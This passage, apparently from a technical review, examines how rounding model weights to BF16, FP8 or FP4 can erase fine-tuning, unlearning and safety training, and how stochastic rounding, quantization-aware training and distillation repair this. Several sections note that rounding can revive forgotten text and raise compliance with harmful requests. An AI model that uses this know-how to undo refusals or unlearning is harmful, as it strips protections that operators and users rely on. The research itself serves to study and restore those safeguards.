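The team chose the low learning rate, which is not the usual one, to study this effect. At the documented rate, the export made no detectable difference, though the model also learned the task much less well. At about twice the low rate, the exported model scored 6 points higher than the original. The loss at the low rate was repeatable, however, with strict accuracy falling in all three laboratories' models for each of three new random seeds. For Falcon-E, writing the trained codes directly into the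 final file kept strict accuracy at 58.79 percent.

### When only weights near zero can change

Starting weights that are scattered between grid points protect a small change only if the weights that training can move are scattered too. Yuan and Yuan found that those weights were not scattered in the 2024 unlearning experiments, in which 4-bit rounding brought back forgotten text.

The training code for those experiments wrote every update directly to BF16 weights. At its learning rate of 0.00001, an update could change only weights smaller than about 0.004. Yuan and Yuan found that 83 percent of the weights never changed. (Singh found that 88 percent of the weights in the part of SmolVLA that controls the robot's movements are above this limit.) If a block whose largest weight is 0.06 is rounded to 4-bit integers from −7 to 7, the grid values are 0.0086 apart, so every weight smaller than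 0.0043 becomes zero. The weights that unlearning changed are therefore the ones that 4-bit rounding sets to zero, in both the original and the unlearned model.

Yuan and Yuan tested this by repeating one of the news-article experiments with stochastic rounding of the weight updates and the training method otherwise unchanged. After 4-bit rounding, the ordinary version scored 30.2 out of 100 on verbatim recall of the articles the models were trained to forget, and the version trained with stochastic rounding scored 0.09. Full-length training with stochastic rounding had removed more than it should, so they also compared models from earlier in training. In those models, 4-bit rounding raised recall by 24.9 points in the ordinary version and by 2.1 points in the stochastic version. The stochastic version's changes were also 79 percent larger, which accounts for part of the difference.

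The return of forgotten text was the main evidence that rounding moves a model back toward its earlier behaviour. At least in this experiment, that return depended heavily on a flaw in the training code. The flaw may also explain some of the disagreement among later studies, because a widely used unlearning toolkit updates BF16 weights directly when it runs on one chip but keeps FP32 master weights when it runs on several.

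### Exact ties between BF16 and FP8

When a developer first converts a BF16 model to FP8, the weights are scattered between FP8 values, but only at certain positions. If the scale is a power of two, converting BF16 to E4M3 drops the last four mantissa bits. Those bits have 16 possible patterns, so a BF16 weight can be at any of 16 evenly spaced positions between one FP8 value and the next. One position is the FP8 value itself, and another is exactly halfway to the next.

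If all 16 patterns are equally common, one weight in 16, or 6.25 percent, lies exactly halfway between two grid points. Wang and Wang counted 6.2 percent in each of nine released models. Scales based on the largest weight in each tensor are rarely powers of two, and with those scales the share was below 1 percent.

The usual rule rounds about half of the ties up and half down. Any upward move smaller than 1/16 of a cell then flips only the ties that had gone down, which are 1/32 of all weights. The average rounded change is therefore s/32, whatever the size of the move within that range. In the million-weight example, about 31,000 weights would change instead of 10,000, so rounding would make the tuning look three times as large as it was. A move of a thousandth of a cell would look 31 times as large.

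This applies when software rounds FP32 master weights straight to FP8, as it may during reinforcement learning. Saving the model in BF16 first erases any change smaller than half a BF16 cell to a weight that started at a BF16 value, so the ties stay as they were.

The ties can disrupt training. Wang and Wang trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, using text generated by a copy one update behind. With round-to-nearest, accuracy averaged 8.1 percent over training when the scales were powers of two and 54.1 percent when they were based on the largest weight. They attribute the difference to small early updates moving tied weights by a whole cell.

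### Another look at the DeepSeek-V3 experiment

An on-grid start may also explain why, in the Tencent experiment, rounding to FP8 removed much of the style that fine-tuning had added. DeepSeek had released the base model in FP8, and Yu and colleagues converted it to BF16 before they fine-tuned it. The conversion shifts a weight by less than 1/16 of an FP8 cell, so the weights may have started on or very near the grid the team later rounded them to. This is an inference, because the team did not report where the weights lay relative to the grid.

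The published rounding errors offer some evidence that many of the weights started on a grid. A floating-point grid looks much the same at any scale, so changing the scale by a tenth should barely affect the rounding error of scattered weights. For weights with a bell-shaped distribution, the difference is about 1 percent. In the experiment, trying scales within about a tenth of the standard one reduced the error by 41 percent, which suggests that some of those scales gave grids on which many of the weights already lay.

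This also helps explain why the cosines were almost equal for the standard copy (0.239) and the copy with the least error (0.235), although the second copy kept far less of the style. A cosine does not depend on the lengths of the vectors being compared. If the published figures describe all the weights together, the component along the fine-tuning delta was at most about 0.6 times as large in the copy with the least error as in the standard copy.

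Other results fit this explanation less well. If DeepSeek had based its scales on the largest weight in each block, standard rounding should have returned the model to its base about as thoroughly as any search, but standard rounding left more than half of the added style. The base also should not have been on a grid with one scale per channel, because a channel crosses many of the blocks to which DeepSeek gave separate scales. Yet choosing per-channel scales by squared error still removed 85 percent of the added style. Anyone with the files could test the explanation by rounding the base model with each set of scales and counting the weights that stay the same.

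If the inference is right, we can learn a lot from the experiment about fine-tuning a model that was already in FP8, but much less about training a model in BF16 and rounding it to FP8 once at the end, as Reflection did with Beam.

### Fine-tuning models released in 8 or 4 bits

Starting on the grid will become more common as developers release models in FP8 or FP4 and others fine-tune them. DeepSeek-V4 and the NVFP4 versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models are early examples of such releases. A developer can also train in low precision and release the weights in BF16, as NVIDIA did with the base versions of Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra, so low-precision training does not cause the problem by itself.

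Rounding puts at risk the changes made by whoever fine-tunes the released model. The original developer's post-training is already part of the rounded weights, so returning to those weights restores that developer's assistant, including its refusals. A hospital that taught a 4-bit model to decline certain medical questions could lose that training when it saved the model in 4 bits again. Someone who trained away the developer's refusals might find that they came back. None of these merging studies tested refusals, so both examples are predictions from the mechanism.

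Converting a 4-bit release to BF16 before fine-tuning does not avoid the problem, because the weights keep their 4-bit values. Starting from the developer's original BF16 weights helps, if they are available, because most of those weights lie between 4-bit values. Another option is to keep the adapter separate and never round its sum with the base weights. In one test by Li and colleagues, this made the model take 24 percent longer to generate each token.

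Many developers test a fine-tuned model with the adapter still separate and merge it only for release. Sandha and colleagues point out that these developers ship a different model from the one they evaluated.

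## Does the copy that generates reinforcement-learning data keep up?

Reinforcement learning creates a similar gap during training, because the optimizer updates one copy of the model while another copy generates the answers.

The optimizer holds FP32 master weights. Software rounds them to BF16 or FP8 and sends the rounded copy to a fast generation engine, which writes several answers to each problem in a batch. A program scores the answers, the trainer computes a weight change that makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the optimizer applies that change to the master weights. Then the software rounds them again. If the change is too small to alter the rounded weights, the engine generates the next answers with the same weights as before.

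### A served copy that trails its master

Gao and Gao measured this in Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 0.000001. The model's published weights are in BF16, so each master weight starts at a BF16 value and has to move halfway to the next one before its served value changes. Only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the served weights changed at each step. They estimate that the served copy reflects the master weights of 50 to 150 steps earlier, in runs that mostly lasted 150 steps. If the learning rate falls toward zero during a run, the served copy can stop changing while the master weights continue to move.

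In a small experiment, the pair used 64 knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. One optimizer step raised accuracy from 17 to 84 percent when the engine used the FP32 weights. When it used the BF16 copy, accuracy was still 19 percent after three steps.

Over a full run, behaviour lagged less than the weights. On the same kind of puzzle, a model trained with ordinary rounding took about 40 steps longer to reach 97 percent than one trained with the remedy described below. Small weights cross their rounding boundaries early, and many small changes in the same direction can add up to a large change in the answers.

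### Why the usual check stays near 1

Training frameworks already check for differences between the trainer and the engine. For each token of an answer, they divide the trainer's probability for that token by the probability the engine recorded when it chose it. A ratio far from 1 means that the answer came from a model noticeably different from the trainer's.

However, the trainer usually does its own calculations in BF16, so it also rounds the master weights before using them. Write m for the master weights, q for the served copy and p for the probability of a token. The check compares

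p_q (trainer) / p_q (engine),

while the lag appears only in

p_m / p_q.

Both parts of the first ratio depend on q, so it stays near 1 however far m has moved. Gao and Gao recorded the average size of each ratio's logarithm. This average stayed at about 0.01 for the first ratio throughout training. For the second ratio, it grew to between 0.10 and 0.16 on mathematics problems and to about 0.45 on knights-and-knaves puzzles. A value of 0.45 means the two copies' probabilities for a token typically differ by a factor of about 1.6.

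### Stochastic rounding and training on the served copy

A proposed remedy, Fair Cast, changes both the rounding and the trainer's calculation. It rounds the weights stochastically when exporting them to the engine that generates the data, so the engine's copy changes by the right amount on average.

An alternative, error feedback, adds what each rounding removes back into the next export, as in compensated summation. The total error over many exports therefore never exceeds one cell. For a model of 1.7 billion parameters, stochastic rounding took 22 milliseconds per export and error feedback took about 38, while an optimizer step took at least 31 seconds.

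The trainer also has to compute its loss on the same copy that generated the answers. The optimizer then applies the resulting gradient to the master weights, as in quantization-aware training. Without this change, the trainer would round the master weights to nearest while the engine used a randomly rounded copy. The ratio between the two copies' probabilities would then contain rounding noise, which the training method would treat as a real difference between models.

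Changing only the rounding was worse than changing nothing. With error feedback alone, accuracy fell to zero in all four long runs. With stochastic rounding alone, a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 61 to 13 percent by step 19, because it began repeating a formatting command. Training on the served copy without changing the rounding made little difference, because the trainer was already using the same rounded weights.

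### Twenty-five matched pairs of runs

Gao and Gao compared Fair Cast with ordinary rounding in 25 pairs of runs with matching models, tasks and random seeds. Fair Cast finished more than one point ahead in 18 pairs, within a point in six and behind in one. The table gives final accuracy for some of the tasks.

| Task | Parameters | Pairs | Round-to-nearest | Fair Cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | 1.7 billion | 3 | 33% | 57% |
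| Knights and knaves | 0.6 billion | 1 | 86.5% | 96.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.6 billion | 3 | 71.3% | 76.4% |
| Competition mathematics | 0.6 billion | 3 | 50.6% | 53.3% |
| Python programming | 1.7 billion | 4 | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| List functions | 1.7 billion | 1 | 66.8% | 52.3% |

Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house, produced the largest difference. With ordinary rounding, the model improved for about 20 steps and reached 57 percent. Its answers then grew longer until many hit the length limit, and accuracy collapsed. Three of the four Fair Cast runs ended at 62 to 70 percent, close to the 69 percent of a run that served the weights in FP32. The fourth fell to 34 percent in its last 15 steps, so Fair Cast made a collapse less likely but did not always prevent it.

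The published average gain of 6.1 points depends heavily on these puzzles. It also appears to use the better of two Fair Cast runs that shared a seed. Using the other run, which collapsed, would lower the average to slightly under 5 points, and leaving out zebra puzzles would lower it to about 2.5. Many of the remaining differences are within the margin of error for a single comparison, which the pair put at about 3 points on a test of 512 problems.

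### A task on which the lag helped

Fair Cast scored 14.5 points lower than ordinary rounding on list functions. By step 29, the Fair Cast model had stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only an answer, typically 13 characters long. The model trained with ordinary rounding kept writing derivations of about 600 tokens.

Gao and Gao explain this by treating the lag as a form of smoothing. Ordinary rounding passes on only those changes that continue in one direction for long enough, so the model cannot commit itself as quickly to whatever earned a reward in the latest batch. They tested the idea by restoring the lag deliberately. Instead of exporting the current master weights, they exported a running average,

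aₜ = (1 − α) aₜ₋₁ + α mₜ,

which trails the master weights by about 1/α steps. With α set to 0.05, or about 20 steps, the model kept its derivations and scored 70.7 and 70.9 percent in two runs. The useful delay on this task was therefore a training choice that ordinary rounding happened to supply.

### Why the finer copy was worse

The lag also affects which format a developer can safely release. Gao and Gao took the FP32 master weights saved during training and converted them to several formats.

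| Master weights from | BF16 | FP16 | FP8, by way of BF16 | FP8, by way of FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming run, round-to-nearest | 58.5% | 16.5% | 60.4% | 28.1% |
| Arithmetic-game run, round-to-nearest | 21.9% | 10.2% | 20.3% | 10.2% |
| Programming run, Fair Cast | 64.6% | 62.2% | 61.0% | 61.0% |

Each master weight equals its served value plus a remainder smaller than half a BF16 cell. The served copy never contained these remainders, so the rewards never reflected their effect. Rounding the master weights to BF16 removes the remainders and reproduces the model that generated the training answers. FP16 cells are an eighth as wide, so rounding to FP16 keeps most of the remainders and produces a model that was never used in training. In the programming run, the FP16 model's answers averaged 1,679 tokens, compared with 344 for the BF16 model.

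The remainders probably do harm by making the master weights overshoot their target. While the served copy stays unchanged, it keeps making the same mistakes, so the optimizer keeps pushing the master weights in the same direction. One step was enough for most of the improvement in the puzzle experiment, but dozens of such steps can accumulate before a typical served weight changes. With Fair Cast, the served copy changes after each step, so the trainer can detect when a mistake has been corrected.

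With ordinary rounding, the gap reached at least 12 points at some checkpoint in only five of nine runs, and at the final checkpoint in only two. With Fair Cast, the master weights and the served copy stayed within 3 points of each other in all 12 runs checked.

Wang and Wang found a case in which converting to BF16 sharply reduced accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on knights-and-knaves puzzles with a served copy at FP8 precision. With ordinary rounding and scales based on the largest weight, the served copy scored 86.8 percent and the FP32 master weights 83.2 percent. Rounding the master weights to BF16 cut accuracy to 20.4 percent. The results differed because the weights started exactly on BF16 values but were scattered between FP8 values. A developer therefore has to test the exact file that users will get, even if it has more bits per weight than the copy used in training.

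### BF16, FP16 and the speed of learning

Nazemi and colleagues at NVIDIA studied the same delay, which they call "weight sticking". To isolate it, they made the trainer and the generation engine produce bit-for-bit identical probabilities when both used the same weights. BF16 still needed more training than FP16 to reach the same reward. After four optimizer steps, 1.16 percent of the BF16 weights had changed, compared with 9.21 percent of the FP16 weights.

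They then simulated versions of BF16 with 8, 9 and 10 mantissa bits instead of 7. Each extra bit made learning faster, and the 10-bit version learned as fast as FP16, which also has 10. This closely links the delay to the spacing between representable values. Stochastically rounding ordinary BF16 weights also closed the gap with FP16 in models of 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters. Both the trainer and the engine had to use these weights, because reward levelled off far below FP16's when only the engine did. This agrees with Gao and Gao's finding that changing only the rounding at export makes training worse.

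Doubling the BF16 learning rate also matched FP16's speed, but at high rewards the model had drifted about 1.5 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. With stochastic rounding, the drift stayed close to FP16's. Other research has linked such drift to forgetting behaviour learned earlier. The practical benefit is mostly speed, however, because models trained in ordinary BF16 usually caught up later on competition mathematics.

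Wang and Wang's results with a BF16 served copy also support simply raising the learning rate, within limits. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged over training was 39.9 percent with ordinary rounding and 55.1 percent with stochastic rounding. Ordinary rounding reached 61.1 percent when they doubled the learning rate and removed its gradual warm-up. At four times the original rate, accuracy fell to 28.0 percent.

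### Sending only the weights that changed

Having few changed weights can save time. The trainer and the generation engine often run on separate machines, and copying a whole model between them after every step is slow. Miahi and Belilovsky instead send only the BF16 values that have changed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cuts each transfer from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes. The engine gets exactly the same BF16 weights as it would from a full copy.

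The practice is spreading. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) reports transfers of 20 to 35 megabytes instead of 1.2 gigabytes for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It also reports that Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others, cut the average update for a trillion-parameter model from 1,024 to 20.3 gibibytes. *Delta Weight Sync*, from the documentation for the widely used training framework verl, describes a similar method.

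These methods preserve everything in the rounded copy, but that copy was already missing most of the latest update. Sending the whole BF16 copy would give the engine the same weights, so sparse transfer does not cause the lag, but it does make the lag harder to remove. Fair Cast changes 2 to 15 percent of the served weights at each step, so Gao and Gao estimate that a transfer of only the changed weights would shrink 5 to 30 times less.

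### Fresh draws and kept draws

The cost of stochastic rounding is much higher in FP8, where most weights start between grid values. Suppose a master weight sits a fraction φ of the way up its cell and does not move at all. Two independent random draws will round it to different values with probability

2φ(1 − φ),

which averages one third if all positions are equally likely. Exporting an unchanged model twice therefore changes about a third of its weights, and the noise does not shrink with the learning rate.

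Wang and Wang measured the effect on an unchanged Qwen3-0.6B. For 16.3 percent of tokens, one stochastically rounded copy gave a probability at least 20 percent higher or lower than another copy. Common training methods limit how far the model can move in response to old answers by ignoring many tokens whose probability has changed by more than 20 percent since the engine chose them. Random rounding can trigger this rule, called clipping, before the model has learned anything.

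Their remedy, draw-once rounding, gives each weight one random number r between 0 and 1 at the start of training and uses it for every export:

q = s · ⌊m/s + r⌋

Any single export rounds with the same probabilities as ordinary stochastic rounding, so it is still right on average for weights that move independently of r. But an unchanged weight now always rounds to the same value. If the master weight moves by d cells (d ≤ 1), the served value changes with probability d.

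The trainer can get the same result by adding (r − ½)s to each master weight once and then rounding to nearest as usual. If the served copy uses the released model's format, it starts out unchanged because the offset is smaller than half a cell. But the master weights are now scattered within their cells, so small updates can change the served copy from the first step.

The pair tested this on knights-and-knaves puzzles with an FP8 copy that was one update behind, as happens when the engine generates answers while the trainer is still running. The table shows accuracy averaged over 60 training steps and three seeds.

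| Model and FP8 scales | Round-to-nearest | Fresh draws | One kept draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, powers of two | 8.1% | 34.3% | 53.7% |
| 0.6 billion, largest weight | 54.1% | 40.2% | 51.3% |
| 1.7 billion, powers of two | 7.8% | 59.3% | 71.6% |
| 1.7 billion, largest weight | 71.7% | 58.9% | 70.8% |

Keeping one random rounding draw beat making fresh draws by 11.1 to 19.4 points. But ordinary rounding did as well as the kept draw when the scales were set from the largest weight, because few weights then started exactly halfway between two representable values and the rest were already scattered. The case for replacing ordinary rounding in FP8 therefore depends on how the scales are set.

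The advantage over fresh draws also depends on the training method. When the engine always had the latest copy, fresh draws were neither consistently better nor consistently worse. With an old copy, the gap on the smaller model was 27 points in one pair of runs that used clipping, but only 3.5 points when importance weights replaced clipping. These weights multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a limit. With a BF16 served copy, fresh draws were 1.9 points ahead in the only pair of runs.

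The reduction in data transferred is clearer. On the smaller model with power-of-two scales, 33 percent of the weights changed at each export with fresh draws, compared with 0.05 percent with a kept draw. The average transfer shrank from 248 megabytes to 0.93 megabytes. A kept draw also protected the model from the loss on conversion to BF16, because the added offsets had moved the master weights off the BF16 grid. None of the 33 runs with a kept draw lost more than five points.

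### Two engines that run the same weights

Even a served copy that matches the trainer's rounded weights exactly can give different probabilities from the trainer. The trainer and the generation engine add up products in different orders and round intermediate results differently, and these differences build up over a long answer. In October 2025, Qi and colleagues proposed a return to FP16 to remove this mismatch.

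The measured mismatch over a whole answer was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. A 1.5-billion-parameter model was then trained on 1,460 mathematics problems, each of which it could already solve some of the time. With a standard method in BF16, its accuracy peaked at 73 percent in one framework and 84 percent in another before collapsing. FP16 training was stable and reached about 99 percent.

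FP16 also shortens the lag between the master weights and the copy that generates data, because its values are spaced more closely than BF16's. The NVIDIA experiments help separate this effect from that of a mismatch between the training and generation engines. Nazemi and colleagues saw BF16 training collapse only when a compiler optimization in the generation engine was on. With it off and the two engines matched exactly, BF16 training was stable but still slower than FP16. The collapse in their setup therefore came from the mismatch between engines, while the slower learning is consistent with the lag.

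Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) illustrates the engine problem with a simple test that rewarded a small model for writing the shortest possible answers. At a learning rate of 0.000001, training failed when the trainer calculated in FP32 and the engine in BF16, because the difference between them triggered clipping. Training succeeded when both calculated in BF16, even though most of the weights in the engine's copy could hardly have changed, so a lagging copy apparently need not prevent learning on an easy task.

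Generating answers in FP8 widens the mismatch between the generation engine and the trainer, but teams have reason to use the faster format because generation can take more than 70 percent of training time. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made generation up to 44 percent faster with FP8 weights and an FP8 key-value cache. They used importance weights to correct for the difference between the FP8 engine and the BF16 trainer. With this correction, an 8-billion-parameter model learned about as well as it did with BF16 throughout, but training of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model still crashed around step 700. When the trainer also calculated in FP8, the larger model stayed close to the BF16 run.

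In *Jet-RL*, Xi, Ruan and colleagues (2026) also recommend using the same FP8 calculations in the trainer and the engine. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23.2 percent on four tests after BF16 training, 13.0 percent when only the engine used FP8, and 25.2 percent when the trainer did too. They argue that long answers make the mismatch worse because errors accumulate. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen2.5-7B learned with a limit of 16,000 tokens but not with 8,000.

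Neither FP8 study measured how far the served copy was behind the master weights. The software in *FP8-RL* rounds 16-bit weights from the trainer to FP8. If those weights are in BF16, the BF16 lag will carry over to the FP8 copy, however well the two engines agree.

### From puzzles to preferences

All of these experiments trained models on tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly logic puzzles, mathematics and code. Gao and Gao's models had at most 4 billion parameters, except for one mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion. Wang and Wang's main comparisons used two models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The NVIDIA team tested models of up to 30 billion parameters and reported only preliminary runs on one with 397 billion. Nobody measured refusals, honesty or agreement with human preferences.

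The lag should also occur when a reward model scores answers for tone or harmlessness, because it depends on the size of the updates, not the source of the reward. Its effect on behaviour is harder to predict. A late change would reach the served copy only if training continued in the same direction for long enough, and a weak preference might not provide a steady enough signal. DPO in its usual form avoids the lag because it learns from a fixed set of answers and needs no served copy during training.

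The closest evidence on behaviour other than accuracy is about answer length. On list-function tasks, the choice of rounding rule determined whether the model wrote out its reasoning. In NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter model, stochastic rounding made answers about 25 percent shorter than ordinary BF16 or FP16 did, and the team has not yet studied why.

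## Does training for the target format repair the loss?

In reinforcement learning, the trainer can detect mistakes caused by rounding if it computes its loss on the same rounded weights that generated the answers. Quantization-aware training applies this idea to the model's release format. A small change that the training loss rewards can then keep growing until it is large enough to survive rounding, but this does not protect changes that the loss does not measure.

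### How one weight crosses the boundary

At each step, the software rounds the master weight w to the target format, runs the network with the rounded value ŵ and measures the loss L. It then updates the master weight:

ŵ = Q(w)

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂ŵ

The second line relies on the straight-through estimator, which leaves out the slope of Q, almost always zero, and computes the gradient as if rounding had returned w unchanged. *QATFACTORY* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework that uses this estimator for NVFP4, MXFP4 and a 4-bit format for personal computers.

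In an FP4 block with a scale of 0.01, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.03 are consecutive grid values, so a master weight of 0.018 rounds to 0.02. Suppose a smaller weight would improve the model's answers, and each training step lowers the master weight by 0.000001. For 500 steps the network keeps computing with 0.02, so lowering the master weight doesn't affect the loss. When the master weight falls below 0.0175, the rounded value drops to 0.015, and the next loss shows whether the drop helped.

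Training in full precision and rounding afterwards could have lost this change. If the full-precision network answered well with a weight of 0.0178, the gradient would have become small after 200 steps, and rounding would have returned the weight to 0.02. In quantization-aware training, the error persists until the rounded value of this or another weight changes, so the gradient keeps updating the weights.

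The method can also leave a weight switching between two rounded values. If the ideal value were 0.0185 and the gradient were proportional to the distance from it, the master weight would hover around 0.0175, and the rounded value would be 0.02 for 70 percent of the steps and 0.015 for 30 percent. The average would equal the ideal value, but the developer can release only one of the two rounded values. Song and colleagues note that methods for suppressing this oscillation do not transfer directly to other rounded quantities, such as the key-value cache.

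### Learning from the original model's probabilities

Ordinary quantization-aware training usually has the model predict the next token in a dataset, so it is further post-training and has its own effects on the model. In January 2026, an NVIDIA team measured those effects in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* by training an NVFP4 copy of a 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron model on about 0.3 billion tokens of the model's own fine-tuning data. The copy predicted held-out text as well as the BF16 original (both had a loss of 0.408), but its probabilities differed from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.311.

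The team's alternative, quantization-aware distillation, trains the rounded copy to match the original model's output probabilities. The original, or teacher, stays fixed in high precision. For each token, the loss is

Σ p_teacher(y) · log(p_teacher(y) / p_student(y)),

summed over every possible next token y. It is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. The distilled copy's KL divergence was 0.004, although its loss on the dataset's own text was slightly higher, at 0.416.

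The choice of target mattered most for models trained with reinforcement learning. AceReason Nemotron 1.1 is a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics and programming.

| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 | 2024 mathematics exam | 2025 mathematics exam | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 original | 73.0% | 63.5% | 54.3% |
| NVFP4, no further training | 69.4% | 58.7% | 52.0% |
| NVFP4, ordinary quantization-aware training | 62.1% | 46.1% | 45.9% |
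| NVFP4, distillation | 71.7% | 62.0% | 53.3% |

Ordinary quantization-aware training did more harm than the rounding it was meant to repair. Data for reinforcement learning usually contain only prompts, so the team trained on the worked examples used earlier to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Training with the ordinary loss function pulled the model back toward those examples. Distillation used the same examples but took its targets from the finished model.

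Adding answers generated by the finished model to the training data did not solve the problem. With this mixture, Nemotron 3 Nano scored 66.0 percent on a graduate-level science test after ordinary quantization-aware training, compared with 71.6 percent after rounding alone and 72.7 percent after distillation. The original model scored 73.0 percent. The NVIDIA team did not repeat the reinforcement learning with rounding in place, so these results do not rule out that approach.

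### Keeping behaviour that no benchmark names

A dataset shows only which token came next, but a teacher model's probabilities also show how likely other tokens were, such as the first word of a refusal. The student is trained to match those probabilities, even for behaviours that nobody has written a test for.

Some evidence suggests that distillation also helps with subjects missing from its training data. AceReason scored 62.0 percent on the 2025 mathematics exam after distillation on programming examples alone, the same score as after distillation on both mathematics and programming. Even distillation on random tokens raised that exam score from 58.7 to 60.0 percent, though it slightly lowered the other two scores. These results are weaker evidence about refusals or tone, because mathematics and programming are closely related and both were central to the model's reinforcement learning.

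Instruction following is the closest the study comes to a behavioural test. Nemotron Nano V2 scored 90.3 percent in BF16 and 89.8 percent after rounding. It scored 89.3 percent with distillation and 86.2 percent with ordinary quantization-aware training. Distillation therefore did little damage, but rounding had caused almost no loss for it to repair.

A low average divergence can also hide the loss of a rare habit. In the panda experiments, one 4-bit method cut the probability of "panda" from about 53 to 28 percent. At that token, the KL divergence between "panda" and all other answers combined is

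0.53 · log(0.53/0.28) + 0.47 · log(0.47/0.72) ≈ 0.14.

If one token in 10,000 depended on the preference, this would add 0.000014 to the average, less than 1% of the distilled model's 0.004. Training would put little pressure on the model to restore the preference unless the data included enough questions about animals.

The method takes little compute compared with the original post-training, using between 0.3 and 6 billion tokens depending on the model. The published scores may be slightly too high, because the team evaluated ten checkpoints from each experiment and reported the one with the best benchmark average.

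### Reinforcement learning with 4-bit rounding in place

In September 2026, Xu and colleagues reported an experiment that applied the rounding during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems for 1,024 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. One run used BF16 throughout. In the other, an NVFP4 copy of the model generated the answers, and the trainer simulated NVFP4 when computing the loss.

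| Version of Qwen3-8B-Base | Format tested | Grade-school mathematics | Competition-style problems (MATH500) | Mean of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | BF16 | 43.5% | 35.4% | 21.0% |
| BF16 reinforcement learning | BF16 | 91.9% | 82.5% | 52.1% |
| The same model, rounded | NVFP4 | 85.6% | 76.3% | 48.1% |
| NVFP4 reinforcement learning | NVFP4 | 87.9% | 80.4% | 50.8% |

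Rounding lowered scores by 4.0 points on average, and training with the rounding in place recovered 2.7 of them. The recovery was uneven, and on grade-school mathematics the NVFP4 run regained only 2.3 of the 6.3 points lost. Training with rounding also shortened each step from 41.8 to 34.0 seconds, because the 4-bit copy generated answers faster. The comparison appears to rest on one training run of each kind.

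The rounded BF16 model kept 27.1 of the 31.1 points that reinforcement learning had added, without any repair. Yet 1,024 steps at this learning rate could move the example weight of 0.02 by only about 0.001, less than half the distance to the nearer FP4 threshold. We would expect most of the gain to survive such small changes if the weights started at scattered positions between FP4 values, because some would be close enough to a threshold to cross it. Some of the 4-point loss probably came from rounding the activations, which NVFP4 also stores in 4 bits, rather than from lost weight changes.

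### Higher scores and less faithful chat

The same team also tested distillation, and the results show why a benchmark average doesn't fully measure repair. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 71.7 percent on eight benchmarks in BF16 and 65.4 percent after simple rounding to NVFP4. Distillation raised the NVFP4 average to 68.9 percent, whether training rounded only the weights or both the weights and the activations.

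The two distilled copies looked equally good on the benchmarks but differed on ordinary chat. The KL divergence from the original was 0.095 for the simply rounded copy, 0.085 for the copy trained with rounded weights and 0.101 for the copy trained with rounded weights and activations. The last copy answered benchmark questions better than the simply rounded copy, but its chat probabilities were slightly further from the original's.

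When the retrained copy scores higher than the original, that is another sign that training has done something other than restore the model. The 230-billion-parameter MiniMax M2.7 averaged 66.9 percent on four tests in its released FP8 form and 69.1 percent after NVFP4 distillation. The gain may be chance or a real improvement, but it is not evidence that the copy behaves like the original.

The main drawback is memory use. Distilling every weight of the 9-billion-parameter model took 167 GiB of graphics memory. Training only a small LoRA adapter took 57 GiB, but the resulting model averaged 67.8 percent instead of 68.9.

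### FP4 training in DeepSeek-V4

The largest documented use of quantization-aware training for FP4 is in the two models described in *DeepSeek-V4*, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. During post-training, the company rounded the expert weights, which take up much of the models' memory, to MXFP4. It also rounded part of the mechanism that chooses which earlier tokens each model attends to.

At each step, the software rounds the FP32 master weights to FP4, then converts them to FP8 for the multiplications. The second conversion loses nothing if the scales of neighbouring FP4 blocks are not too far apart, because FP8 has two more exponent bits than FP4 and can absorb the differences. DeepSeek checked that its weights met this condition, so it could reuse its FP8 training software unchanged. The gradient for the FP8 weights goes straight to the master weights.

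The model uses real FP4 weights when it generates text for reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this makes its sampling behaviour fully consistent with that of the deployed model. DeepSeek also applied FP4 training to the specialist models that served as teachers. In the last stage, it trained a single model to match the probabilities of more than ten specialists on text that the single model itself had written.

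This design removes one source of loss, because post-training shapes the rounded model that users will get. DeepSeek's use of the method shows that it is practical for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. But DeepSeek gives no comparison with a version trained normally and rounded afterwards, so we can't tell from its results how much accuracy or behaviour the method preserves.

### Restoring refusals

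Training for a target format does not protect refusals by itself. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with harmful requests. The original model complied 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 17.4 percent after 4-bit rounding with AWQ, which involves no training. After quantization-aware training on harmless chats, the model complied 16.9 percent of the time, even though its score on a test of conversational quality rose slightly, from 6.65 to 6.71.

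Their repair uses DPO to train the quantized model to prefer the original model's answer to each prompt over its own. The training updates a LoRA adapter and rounds the adapter's contribution at every step. To limit side effects, it changes only the weights that seem most important for safety. Each weight's importance score is the size of the weight multiplied by its gradient, averaged over a set of prompts.

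| Share of weights the repair may change | Harmful requests answered | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% (default) | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Most of the weights are therefore safety-critical. In a separate comparison, updating every weight with ordinary DPO reduced harmful answers to 1.5 percent and took 9.6 GPU hours, while Q-resafe reduced them to 1.6 percent and took 1.2 GPU hours. The starting figure of 42.2 percent appears to come from a model that had been fine-tuned as well as rounded, so the repair probably undid damage from both.

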